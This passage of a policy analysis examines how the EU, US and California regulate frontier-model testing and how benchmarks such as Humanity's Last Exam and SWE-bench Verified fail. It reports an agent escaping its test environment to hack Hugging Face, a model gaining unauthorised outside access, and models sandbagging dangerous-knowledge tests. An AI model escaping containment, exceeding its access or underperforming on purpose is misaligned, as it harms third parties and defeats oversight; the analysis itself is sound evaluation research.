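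A developer can contest the classification in two ways. When it notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. Poor benchmark results would presumably support that argument, so the developer has a reason not to try very hard to get the model's best performance. If the Commission designates the model anyway, the developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new, detailed and objective reasons. Six months is a long time in this industry; OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra.

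### What the EU demands of a developer's own tests

Once a model is in the systemic-risk class, Article 55 requires its developer to evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, or red teaming, and the developer must then assess and reduce the risks it finds. Another part of the Act requires the developer to document the evaluation strategy, results, criteria and metrics.

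This is the closest the Act comes to a rule about test quality, but its two requirements, that tests be standardised and that they reflect the state of the art, can conflict. Agreeing on a standard takes time, so the newest methods often don't have one. For example, Anthropic's two-day trials with expert teams are probably closer to the state of the art in biology than any multiple-choice benchmark, but they are much harder for another laboratory to repeat. A protocol could also meet both requirements without measuring the risk in question.

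Until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, developers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply, and the current code contains rules on the quality of tests. Verifying developers' claims is a further problem. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to develop the ability to check claims about compute and evaluation results.

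### When the Commission runs the test

The Commission has had the power to do some of that checking since 2 August 2026. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, can evaluate a model to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the documents it has requested are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel. It must first consult a board of member states, and it can begin with a "structured dialogue" about the developer's internal tests and safeguards. If it then requests access to the model, it must give its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline and state the fines for refusal.

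The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure in more detail. Access can extend to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it, and can include every level of access that the developer's employees have. The developer may not impose limits that materially impede an appropriate evaluation. These provisions could considerably improve elicitation. SecureBio tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards because OpenAI chose to supply one, but the Commission could probably require a developer to do so. The Commission can also require the developer to stop logging the Commission's access where the integrity or confidentiality of the evaluation depends on this. Otherwise the developer might learn the test questions from the logs, which could contaminate tests of its next model.

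The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It normally selects them through an open call, though it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. In judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, any earlier appointments by the Commission, and contracts with the developer or any of its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must also declare their interests and protect confidential information. Applying these criteria strictly could exclude some of the most experienced evaluators, since organisations such as METR and SecureBio get their experience by working with developers.

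All these rules concern who carries out the test and what access they get. The regulation sets no requirements for the test method and does not mention repeated runs, margins of error, elicitation or evidence that the tasks measure the risk under investigation. The only technical minimums it provides for are the speed and capacity of the access that the developer supplies. Article 92 gave the Commission the job of setting "the detailed arrangements and the conditions for the evaluations", so the Commission could arguably have included standards for the tests.

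### How a developer can answer the Commission

A developer can object to an expert as soon as the Commission appoints one, but only by arguing that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria for expertise and independence. The Commission may end the appointment if the developer's evidence proves this "manifestly and unequivocally".

The developer's best chance to challenge the test itself comes later, if the Commission moves towards a fine. The Commission must first send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, and the developer can attach further evidence. The developer also gets access to the Commission's file. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the documents in the file without redactions, but not the Commission's internal papers. If the file contains the test's prompts, settings and answers, those experts could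 look for scoring errors, or rerun the test and show that the result changes. But the regulation does not list these among the records an evaluator must keep.

Besides imposing fines, the Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model, or withdraw or recall it. The regulation's rules on replies and access to the file apply to fining cases. For other measures, the AI Act borrows a more general right from EU product safety rules, which normally give a company at least ten working days to comment. In urgent cases the Commission can act faster. If it sees a risk of serious damage and what appears at first sight to be an infringement, it can keep a model off the market before opening fining proceedings.

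EU judges can also examine the evidence afterwards, and they apply something like a test of validity. In *Commission v Tetra Laval*, a 2005 merger case, the Court of Justice held that courts must check whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and whether it can support the conclusions the Commission draws from it. A developer could use this principle to argue that a benchmark score does not justify a recall. But a ruling might take years, and judges have usually left the Commission some discretion on complex technical questions.

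### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission began by requesting documents. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions about Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, most of which were not already in informal contact with the office. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but the powers in Article 92 belong to the Commission, not ENISA.

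Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office judged the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked them about security, external evaluation and monitoring. The Commission asked further questions in November, including some about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

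Nothing suggests that the Commission had started an Article 92 evaluation by early December. The open letter in November still called on it to move from information requests to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' answers and that formal investigations could open that month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

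Staffing may explain part of the caution. The evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. That exception could matter for an agent that escaped during a test, and for any attempt by the Commission to evaluate a model before its release.

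### The American order and its classified benchmark

The US government took a very different approach with *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June. It directs several federal agencies to create a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's main codebreaking and electronic intelligence agency, makes the final determination but must consult other officials.

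Developers can ask the government whether a model they are working on meets the definition. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. They also help the government choose those partners. The order explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was not especially good at hacking would fall outside the benchmark as the order describes it.

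The public text sets no standard for the test's quality. Because the benchmark is secret, outsiders cannot tell how many tasks it has, how well testers elicit a model's abilities, or whether anyone has compared the scores with success in real cyberattacks. The agencies are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order provides no appeal and creates no right enforceable in court. Its defenders could reply that a company has little need of an appeal when it can decline to take part, which would be a good answer if participation were really optional.

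The order uses the term "AI", but another order replaced "AI" with "SI" in federal usage in September 2026. Newer federal documents may therefore use "SI" for the same kinds of models.

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline in early August but did not publish it. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official defended the decision, saying, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders still did not know about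 it.

According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), people whom officials had briefed said that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. That exclusion cannot be based on a capability test, because publishing a model's weights does not make it worse at hacking. There may be practical reasons for the exclusion, such as the difficulty of restricting a model that is already public, but as a result the framework can treat two models with identical scores differently.

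### The argument over secrecy

The government has legitimate reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Hickok (2026), who criticises the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, acknowledges that adversaries could use a public benchmark to work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Secrecy also protects the test from contamination and helps the government keep the trust of developers, who would be reluctant to hand over an unreleased model without a promise of confidentiality.

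Hickok objects that decisions nobody can see are hard to contest. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Smaller developers and independent researchers cannot find out where the threshold lies, how officials chose it or whether they apply it consistently. She also points to reports from June that the administration had asked CAISI, the government's civilian testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments of models.

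*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu and published by the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy organisation, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside party able to catch errors. The order spreads authority a little more widely than this suggests, because it assigns the benchmark jointly to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and names others to be consulted. But the objection mostly stands, because the NSA helps to build the test and then makes the final decision.

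Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, assess the evaluations. The centres have secure facilities and staff who know the field, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would examine. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that this would take extra time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already work for the Defense Department.

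That last point is also a weakness, since the NSA belongs to the same department. The centres would be less independent of the agency whose test they were checking than of OpenAI or Anthropic. Even so, they could rerun the benchmark, look for scoring errors and compare its results with what models do in realistic attacks, without making any questions public. The government could then publish the error rates, because its strong case for keeping the tasks secret applies much less to evidence of how well they work.

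### Restrictions without a published test

Much of the government's influence over releases seems to come from outside the order's procedure. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and the public lost access to them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary. Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, had apparently prompted the decision, which was not based on any formal testing process or agreed threshold.

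Later that month OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared a wider release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events have made the framework "voluntary" in name only, because every developer has seen what can happen to a company the government restricts. The Center, a liberal think tank that often criticises Trump, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

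Companies have less legal protection when the government relies on export controls. Just Security, an online law journal, argued in June that the president would need authority from Congress to create a mandatory permit for AI models, and that the order does not invoke any. Export controls already have a legal basis, mainly the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The usual rules for judicial review of agency decisions do not apply to decisions the Commerce Department makes under that act, though a company could still bring a constitutional claim. The government might therefore never have to defend the quality of its evidence, whereas an EU court could require the Commission to do so.

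More recent reporting suggests that this informal control has grown. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. He also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work.

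The encryption case resembles the hypothetical rule about expert mathematical reasoning, but in VandeHei's account the government acted on what the companies told it about their research, not on a benchmark score. This may well have been better evidence, because a direct discovery of weaknesses in encryption is a clearer sign of danger than success on olympiad problems, and waiting for a validated test would have delayed the government by months. But outsiders cannot tell whether the decisions to reject or pull back other models had equally good grounds.

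### California's law and the bills

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets developers choose both the capability tests and the thresholds for catastrophic risk. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Each company must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon that kills more than 50 people. Before releasing a new frontier model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved.

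The company must describe how it uses national and international standards, but it need not follow any particular one or hire an outside evaluator. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a company fails to publish what the law requires, breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. A company that honestly describes a poor test can therefore comply. Publication does let others criticise the method, which they cannot do as fully with the classified benchmark.

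Using compute to decide which models deserve attention, as SB 53 does, could also leave out some highly capable models. If Kaplan counts operations as the statute does, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, his figures for Anthropic's 2026 models imply that some frontier models may fall below the law's compute threshold. A company that has trained one model above the threshold would still have to publish a framework. But the duty to report on a new model before release might not cover efficient, highly capable models that a capability test could catch. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it is less likely to miss such models.

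Another Californian bill, SB 813, would have made legal liability depend on outside assessment. In the version that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, the attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI models, after reviewing each organisation's plan for reducing risk. Developers of certified models would gain some protection from lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Supporters of similar schemes now usually call such a body an independent verification organisation (IVO). The quality of the test would matter a great deal, because a mistaken certificate could leave a dangerous model in use and also weaken an injured person's legal claim.

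Congress is considering several proposals. The best known is the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to the Congressional Research Service's July briefing, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it would outline frameworks for transparency and assessment, and security testing of frontier models. At the time of the briefing it was a discussion draft, which the two representatives had circulated for comment but not formally introduced. A separate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment.

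The FRONTIER AI Act had reached Congress by August. The Center for American Progress describes it as an early attempt to address the disclosure and review problems it sees in the administration's actions. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and must be reintroduced. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI, and will control the next Congress.

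The law firm Pillsbury noted in June that a bipartisan discussion draft of a federal law would temporarily override certain state AI laws. If that provision became law and covered SB 53, developers' duty to publish their methods could end before any federal standard for the tests existed.

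## Audits of existing benchmarks

A regulator who wants "appropriate" benchmarks, as the AI Act puts it, could start by reading the questions in existing ones, checking the answers and comparing the tasks with what the creators say they measure. Researchers have done this for several hundred benchmarks and found faults in nearly all of them, though some faults matter much more than others for regulation.

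### What reviews of many benchmarks found

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how the creators of language-model benchmarks justified their claims. They started with 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model cut those to 522. Twenty-nine experts then discarded papers that did not introduce a substantially new benchmark and answered a fixed list of questions about the remaining 445. The questions covered how the creators defined the ability they were testing, where they got the tasks, how they scored the answers and what evidence of construct validity they offered.

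About 78% of the papers defined the ability they tested, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53% gave some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure.

Reasoning was one of the most common subjects, at 18.5% of the benchmarks. Some reasoning benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Bean and colleagues warn that a good score on these questions would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. They consider GSM8K, a set of word problems for schoolchildren, generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but think its creators should have explained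 how such problems relate to logical reasoning more broadly.

These percentages describe what the creators wrote, which is only indirect evidence of how well their benchmarks work. A sound benchmark may come with a poor paper, and a weak argument for validity still counts towards the 53%. The figures are also approximate, because when two reviewers read each paper in a random sample of 46, their agreement averaged about 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which probably include many of the tests in system cards.

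*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviews criticism of benchmarks in about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024. The team found these by following citations from well-cited critiques, and sorted the complaints into nine groups, including poor documentation, weak construct validity, commercial pressure and gaming. One study they cite examined 24 leading language-model benchmarks and found that only four came with scripts for replicating the results. Another compared medical benchmarks with what clinicians wanted from AI and found none for the tasks clinicians most urgently requested.

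A collection of critiques can show what goes wrong with benchmarks but not how often. This one is still awkward for the Commission, which has to decide which benchmarks are good enough to help classify a model as a systemic risk. Its own researchers conclude that benchmarks need as much scrutiny as the models they test, although the paper carries a disclaimer that this is not the Commission's official position.

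### The missing tests for loss of control

A well-made benchmark can still be unrelated to the risk a regulator is worried about. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities and tendencies that the EU's code of practice tells developers to consider. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label every question, after checking its labels against human experts' labels on a sample of 597.

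The model found no questions about evading human oversight, self-replication, self-improvement or automated AI research. These abilities are central to most accounts of how people might lose control of an AI system. It found five questions on autonomy, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 31 on cyberattacks. It linked more than 100,000 questions to hallucination, mostly because it counted a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination.

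All these questions came from six benchmarks. MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, supplied 59%, and BBQ, a test of social bias, another 30%. The other four cover common sense, resistance to popular falsehoods, a mixture of difficult tasks, and expert academic knowledge. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks, though coding skill is relevant to cyberattacks and AI research. Caban later described the result as zero coverage "across the entire public benchmark corpus", which goes well beyond the evidence from six benchmarks.

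None of these six benchmarks was designed to detect loss of control. One of them, Humanity's Last Exam, barred contributors from submitting anything related to weapons of mass destruction. Some of the model's labels are also hard to believe. It classified 1,852 of the exam's 2,500 academic questions as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. The zeros are easier to accept, since school exams and bias tests are unlikely to include tasks that require a model to copy itself to another computer.

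Public tests of the missing abilities existed by then. OpenAI's MLE-bench tests agents on machine-learning engineering, and the UK's AI Security Institute had published RepliBench, which tests the skills an agent would need to replicate itself. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that specialised evaluations exist, including confidential ones by METR and Apollo Research. Their more defensible conclusion is that reporting scores on popular general benchmarks does not show that a developer has assessed systemic risks.

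The specialised tests also have problems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates studies of abilities relevant to loss of control for construct, content and external validity. It finds only weak support for loss-of-control scenarios, but attributes this to immature tests and warns against reading it as evidence that the risk is low.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

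Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has been examined unusually closely. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote its 2,500 questions for a share of $500,000 in prizes, according to the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), who describe the exam in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. To keep the exam hard, the organisers accepted only questions that leading models failed. They logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 reached human reviewers.

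A filter like this raises the share of questions with wrong answers. If a contributor supplied a wrong answer, a model that solved the problem correctly appeared to have failed, and the question was kept. If 2% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answers and nearly all of those were kept, they would make up about 1,400 of the 13,000 remaining questions, or 11%. Reviewers could not be relied on to catch these errors, because the organisers did not expect them to verify every solution in full.

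In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) against published papers. About 29% had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. HLE's creators found lower figures in their own audits. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, then reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689.

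| Auditor | Questions | Share with a problem | What counted as a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology, text only | About 29% | Published research contradicts the answer |
| HLE's creators | Whole public set, by sampling | 15.4% | Experts still disagree after discussion with the author |
| HLE's creators | Biology, chemistry and health | 18%, or 25% | Several reviewers weigh the objection, or one dissenter is enough |
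| Zhai and colleagues | All subjects, text only | About 26%, as their scores imply | The team changed the question or the answer |

Much of the disagreement comes from the rule for counting an error. HLE's creators say that one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer others had doubted. They add that some questions draw on contributors' own laboratory experience, which an outsider cannot easily look up. These are fair objections to relying on a single checker, but even the lowest estimated error rate, 15.4%, is high for a test meant to distinguish the best models.

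If the answer key to a 100-question exam has 15 wrong answers, a model that gets every question right scores 85. A model that can solve 90% of the questions will score about 76 or 77, if it does equally well on both kinds of question and never happens to give the key's wrong answer. If a regulator had set a capability threshold at 80, the rule would not cover this model. A score of 95 would be suspicious, since the model must have reproduced at least ten of the key's mistakes.

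Zhai and colleagues measured how the revisions changed models' scores. On text-only questions, GPT-5.2 scored 33.4% with the original exam and 43.3% with the revised one, while Gemini 3 Pro rose from 40.4% to 48.2%. On the items whose question or answer had changed, GPT-5.2 went from 14% to 52%. Dividing its overall gain by its gain on those items gives the share of such items shown in the table, roughly 26%. Counting all 1,143 revisions would give a much higher share, but some of them changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which doesn't affect the score.

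The revision changed the ranking of the seven models in the paper's table only by breaking a tie between two of them. A regulator ranking the models by capability would therefore have learned much the same from the faulty exam, but a rule with a fixed passing score could have given the wrong result. The revision may also be somewhat circular, because the team used models' answers to help find suspicious questions. Human experts made the final decisions, but they may have checked less carefully for errors where the models agreed with the answer key.

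HLE's creators responded to the criticism by paying people to report errors, removing questions that a web search could answer, and announcing a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling. The original remains in use. Artificial Analysis included it in the January 2026 version of its index, so HLE's errors affect that index.

### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

Coding benchmarks usually have no answer key. SWE-bench, which a Princeton-led team released in 2023, gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and runs software tests on the model's fix. If the tests are too strict, correct fixes fail.

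OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. It asked 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks and discarded about 68% based on their reviews, often because the tests were unfair or the bug report was too vague. OpenAI released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability.

In February 2026 OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. The audit found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of these tasks. Some tests required a detail, such as a function name, that the bug report did not mention, and others checked for features that the report did not describe.

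That comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a programmer who fixed every bug properly might score only 84%. The best models already scored about 81%, so most of the gap between them and a perfect score may have had little to do with coding skill. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI competes with other companies on these rankings, so it is not a neutral judge, but the tasks are public and anyone can check its examples.

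It is worrying that so many faults in SWE-bench survived a review by 93 professionals. Faults are common in other benchmarks too. Caban cites a study of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents that found flawed tasks in seven and flawed scoring in seven.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Even when every task is sound, people can disagree about what a failure means. In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which became one of the most disputed reasoning evaluations. They worried that models had memorised the usual mathematics benchmarks, so they used four puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust.

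The best known of the four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With $N$ disks this takes at least $2^N - 1$ moves. In another puzzle, the player must get pairs of people across a river in a small boat, under rules about who may be left with whom. The other two involve swapping checkers and rearranging blocks.

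The team compared "reasoning" models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, with ordinary versions of the same or similar models. The pairs included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Each model tried each puzzle 25 times. A simulator checked every move, and an attempt failed if any move was wrong.

On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or outperformed the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds failed every time. As the reasoning models approached that point, they began to write less, even though they were far from their length limit. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. The team concluded that these models do not develop general problem-solving skills and may face fundamental barriers.

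Critics soon found that the team had wrongly counted the models' failures on versions of the river puzzle that have no solution, those with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three. The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), made this point. Alex Lawsen wrote it with Claude's help and later said it had begun as a joke.

Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of space, because they could write at most 64,000 tokens (short pieces of text). This limit can explain failures on the largest Hanoi puzzles. If a move takes about ten tokens, a 15-disk solution requires some 328,000. But the limit can't explain why the models began failing at around eight to ten disks, since a ten-disk solution needs only about 10,000 tokens.

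A better objection concerns the scoring. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability $p$, regardless of the size of the puzzle. Its chance of completing the whole sequence is

$$P(\text{success}) = p^{\,2^N - 1}.$$

With $p = 0.99$, the model succeeds 73% of the time with five disks, 28% with seven and 8% with eight, and almost never with ten. It is equally accurate at every step, although the graph looks like a sudden collapse in reasoning. Occasional slips would not explain the shrinking chains of thought that the Apple team also saw, or the failures after only a few moves in small, solvable river puzzles.

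Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they did very well. This shows they could express the solution compactly, but the program is a standard textbook exercise that probably appeared many times in their training data. He replaced a test of careful execution with one that a model could pass by recall.

Reruns partly supported each side. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had models work through the Hanoi puzzle in smaller stages, and the models still struggled at around eight disks. Models did solve river puzzles with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed, but these puzzles are easier than their size suggests because the boat has to hold at least four people, which lets one pair ferry the others across in turn.

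Later that year Meyerson and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that their system had completed a 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used each call to a language model to work out a single move and chose the answer by a vote across several calls. Since they also supplied the strategy, the result is weak evidence about planning, but it shows that better elicitation can overcome the errors that build up over a long task.

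Apple's paper probably found a real weakness in how early-2025 models carried out long procedures without tools. Its evidence for a fundamental barrier to reasoning was much weaker, and such a barrier is hard to reconcile with later progress, including the work on encryption that the US government asked developers to pause. A regulator who accepted the paper's conclusion in 2025 might have decided that reasoning models needed little attention.

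### Contamination

The Apple team had good reason to distrust familiar questions. In 2023 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Eriksson and colleagues recount that it regularly solved easy problems published before 5 September 2021 but none of the easy problems published later. Such a sharp break is hard to explain except by memorisation.

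GSM8K is a less extreme case. When other researchers wrote new questions in the same style, some models did noticeably worse on them, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the original bug fixes or details of the tasks. A 2024 study cited by Eriksson and colleagues found that only nine of 30 models came with any report of how much their training data overlapped with the tests.

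Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a simple model of how contamination wears out a benchmark. If question $j$ has difficulty $\theta_j$, the best models have capability $c$, and $z_j$ is the question's exposure on a scale from 0 to 1, its power to tell those models apart is

$$d_j = \phi(\theta_j - c)\,(1 - z_j).$$

The function $\phi$ is highest when difficulty and capability match. A question loses its value if all the leading models can solve it, if none of them can, or if they have already seen it. At an exposure of 0.8, even a question of ideal difficulty keeps only a fifth of its power. Nobody can yet measure $z_j$ well, so the formula is more useful for understanding the problem than for correcting a score.

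Keeping questions secret slows this process, and HLE has a private set for detecting models that have overfitted to the public questions. But FutureHouse and Alibaba could find HLE's errors only because most of its questions were public.

Developers can also deliberately lower a model's scores. Researchers cited by Eriksson and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge but normally on harmless ones, and both models did so. A developer hoping to stay below a threshold could do the same, and an audit of the test questions would not reveal it.

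### Choosing which scores to publish

Scores can mislead even if the questions are sound and no model has seen them, because developers often decide which results the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking in which users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It analysed about two million of these contests and found that a few large developers could test many versions privately and publish only the result they liked. Meta privately tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

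If all 27 versions were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of ten points, the highest score would be about 20 points above that version's true level, on average. In practice the versions differ in quality, so a developer who picks the top scorer is selecting for both quality and luck.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also found that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from Chatbot Arena, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. In the paper's experiments, training on such data more than doubled a model's success rate on a related test.

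LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, replied that it had published its policy on private testing a year earlier and that the policy applied to every developer. It denied that a company was treated unfairly when another chose to submit more versions. It also pointed out that the training result came from a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, not from the live leaderboard. The point about the training result is a good one, but the defence of private testing is less convincing, since a small laboratory can seldom afford to build 27 versions of a model, and people who saw only the ranking could not tell how many a company had tried. New votes after release would gradually remove the effect of luck from a score, but only if the company released the version it had tested.

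Meta advertised the high LMArena score of an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, but the version it released to the public ranked much lower. LMArena said this was not what it expected of developers and tightened its rules.

### Sound questions and wrong conclusions

Even if auditors fixed all these problems, a benchmark could still be useless for predicting performance outside the test. Eriksson and colleagues describe software that appeared to be very good at finding collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, and the software had learned to detect the drain. A doctor checking the test's diagnoses one by one might have found them all correct. Researchers discovered the problem only when they removed the images that showed drains and performance fell by more than 20%.

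Other problems appear only when researchers compare scores across many models to check convergent and discriminant validity, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes as the core of construct validity. Many safety benchmarks are not distinct enough from tests of general ability. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study in which scores on several widely used safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, rose closely with models' general capability. A developer could therefore present an ordinary capability gain as progress on safety.

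Even agreement among benchmarks does not show that any of them predicts what a model can do in a laboratory or on a company's network. Correcting every answer in HLE would not show this either. "Humanity's Last Exam", the paper that introduced the benchmark, states that a high score would demonstrate expert performance on closed academic questions but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own.

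## Experiments on whether the same test gives the same result

Even if auditors have corrected every question in a benchmark, a regulator still needs to know whether a model's score would stay about the same if somebody reran the test, reworded the instructions, changed the harness or picked another set of equally good questions. Researchers study this by keeping the model fixed and varying something else. Rerunning an unchanged test often changes the score by less than a point, but using different questions or a different harness can change it much more.

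### Sampling error and a legal threshold

A model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, a score of 80%, and a law applies to models that can score 75%. Suppose the questions are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, and that success on one has no bearing on success on another. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the score on such a sample and the score on the whole pool, is then

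$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} \approx 0.028,$$

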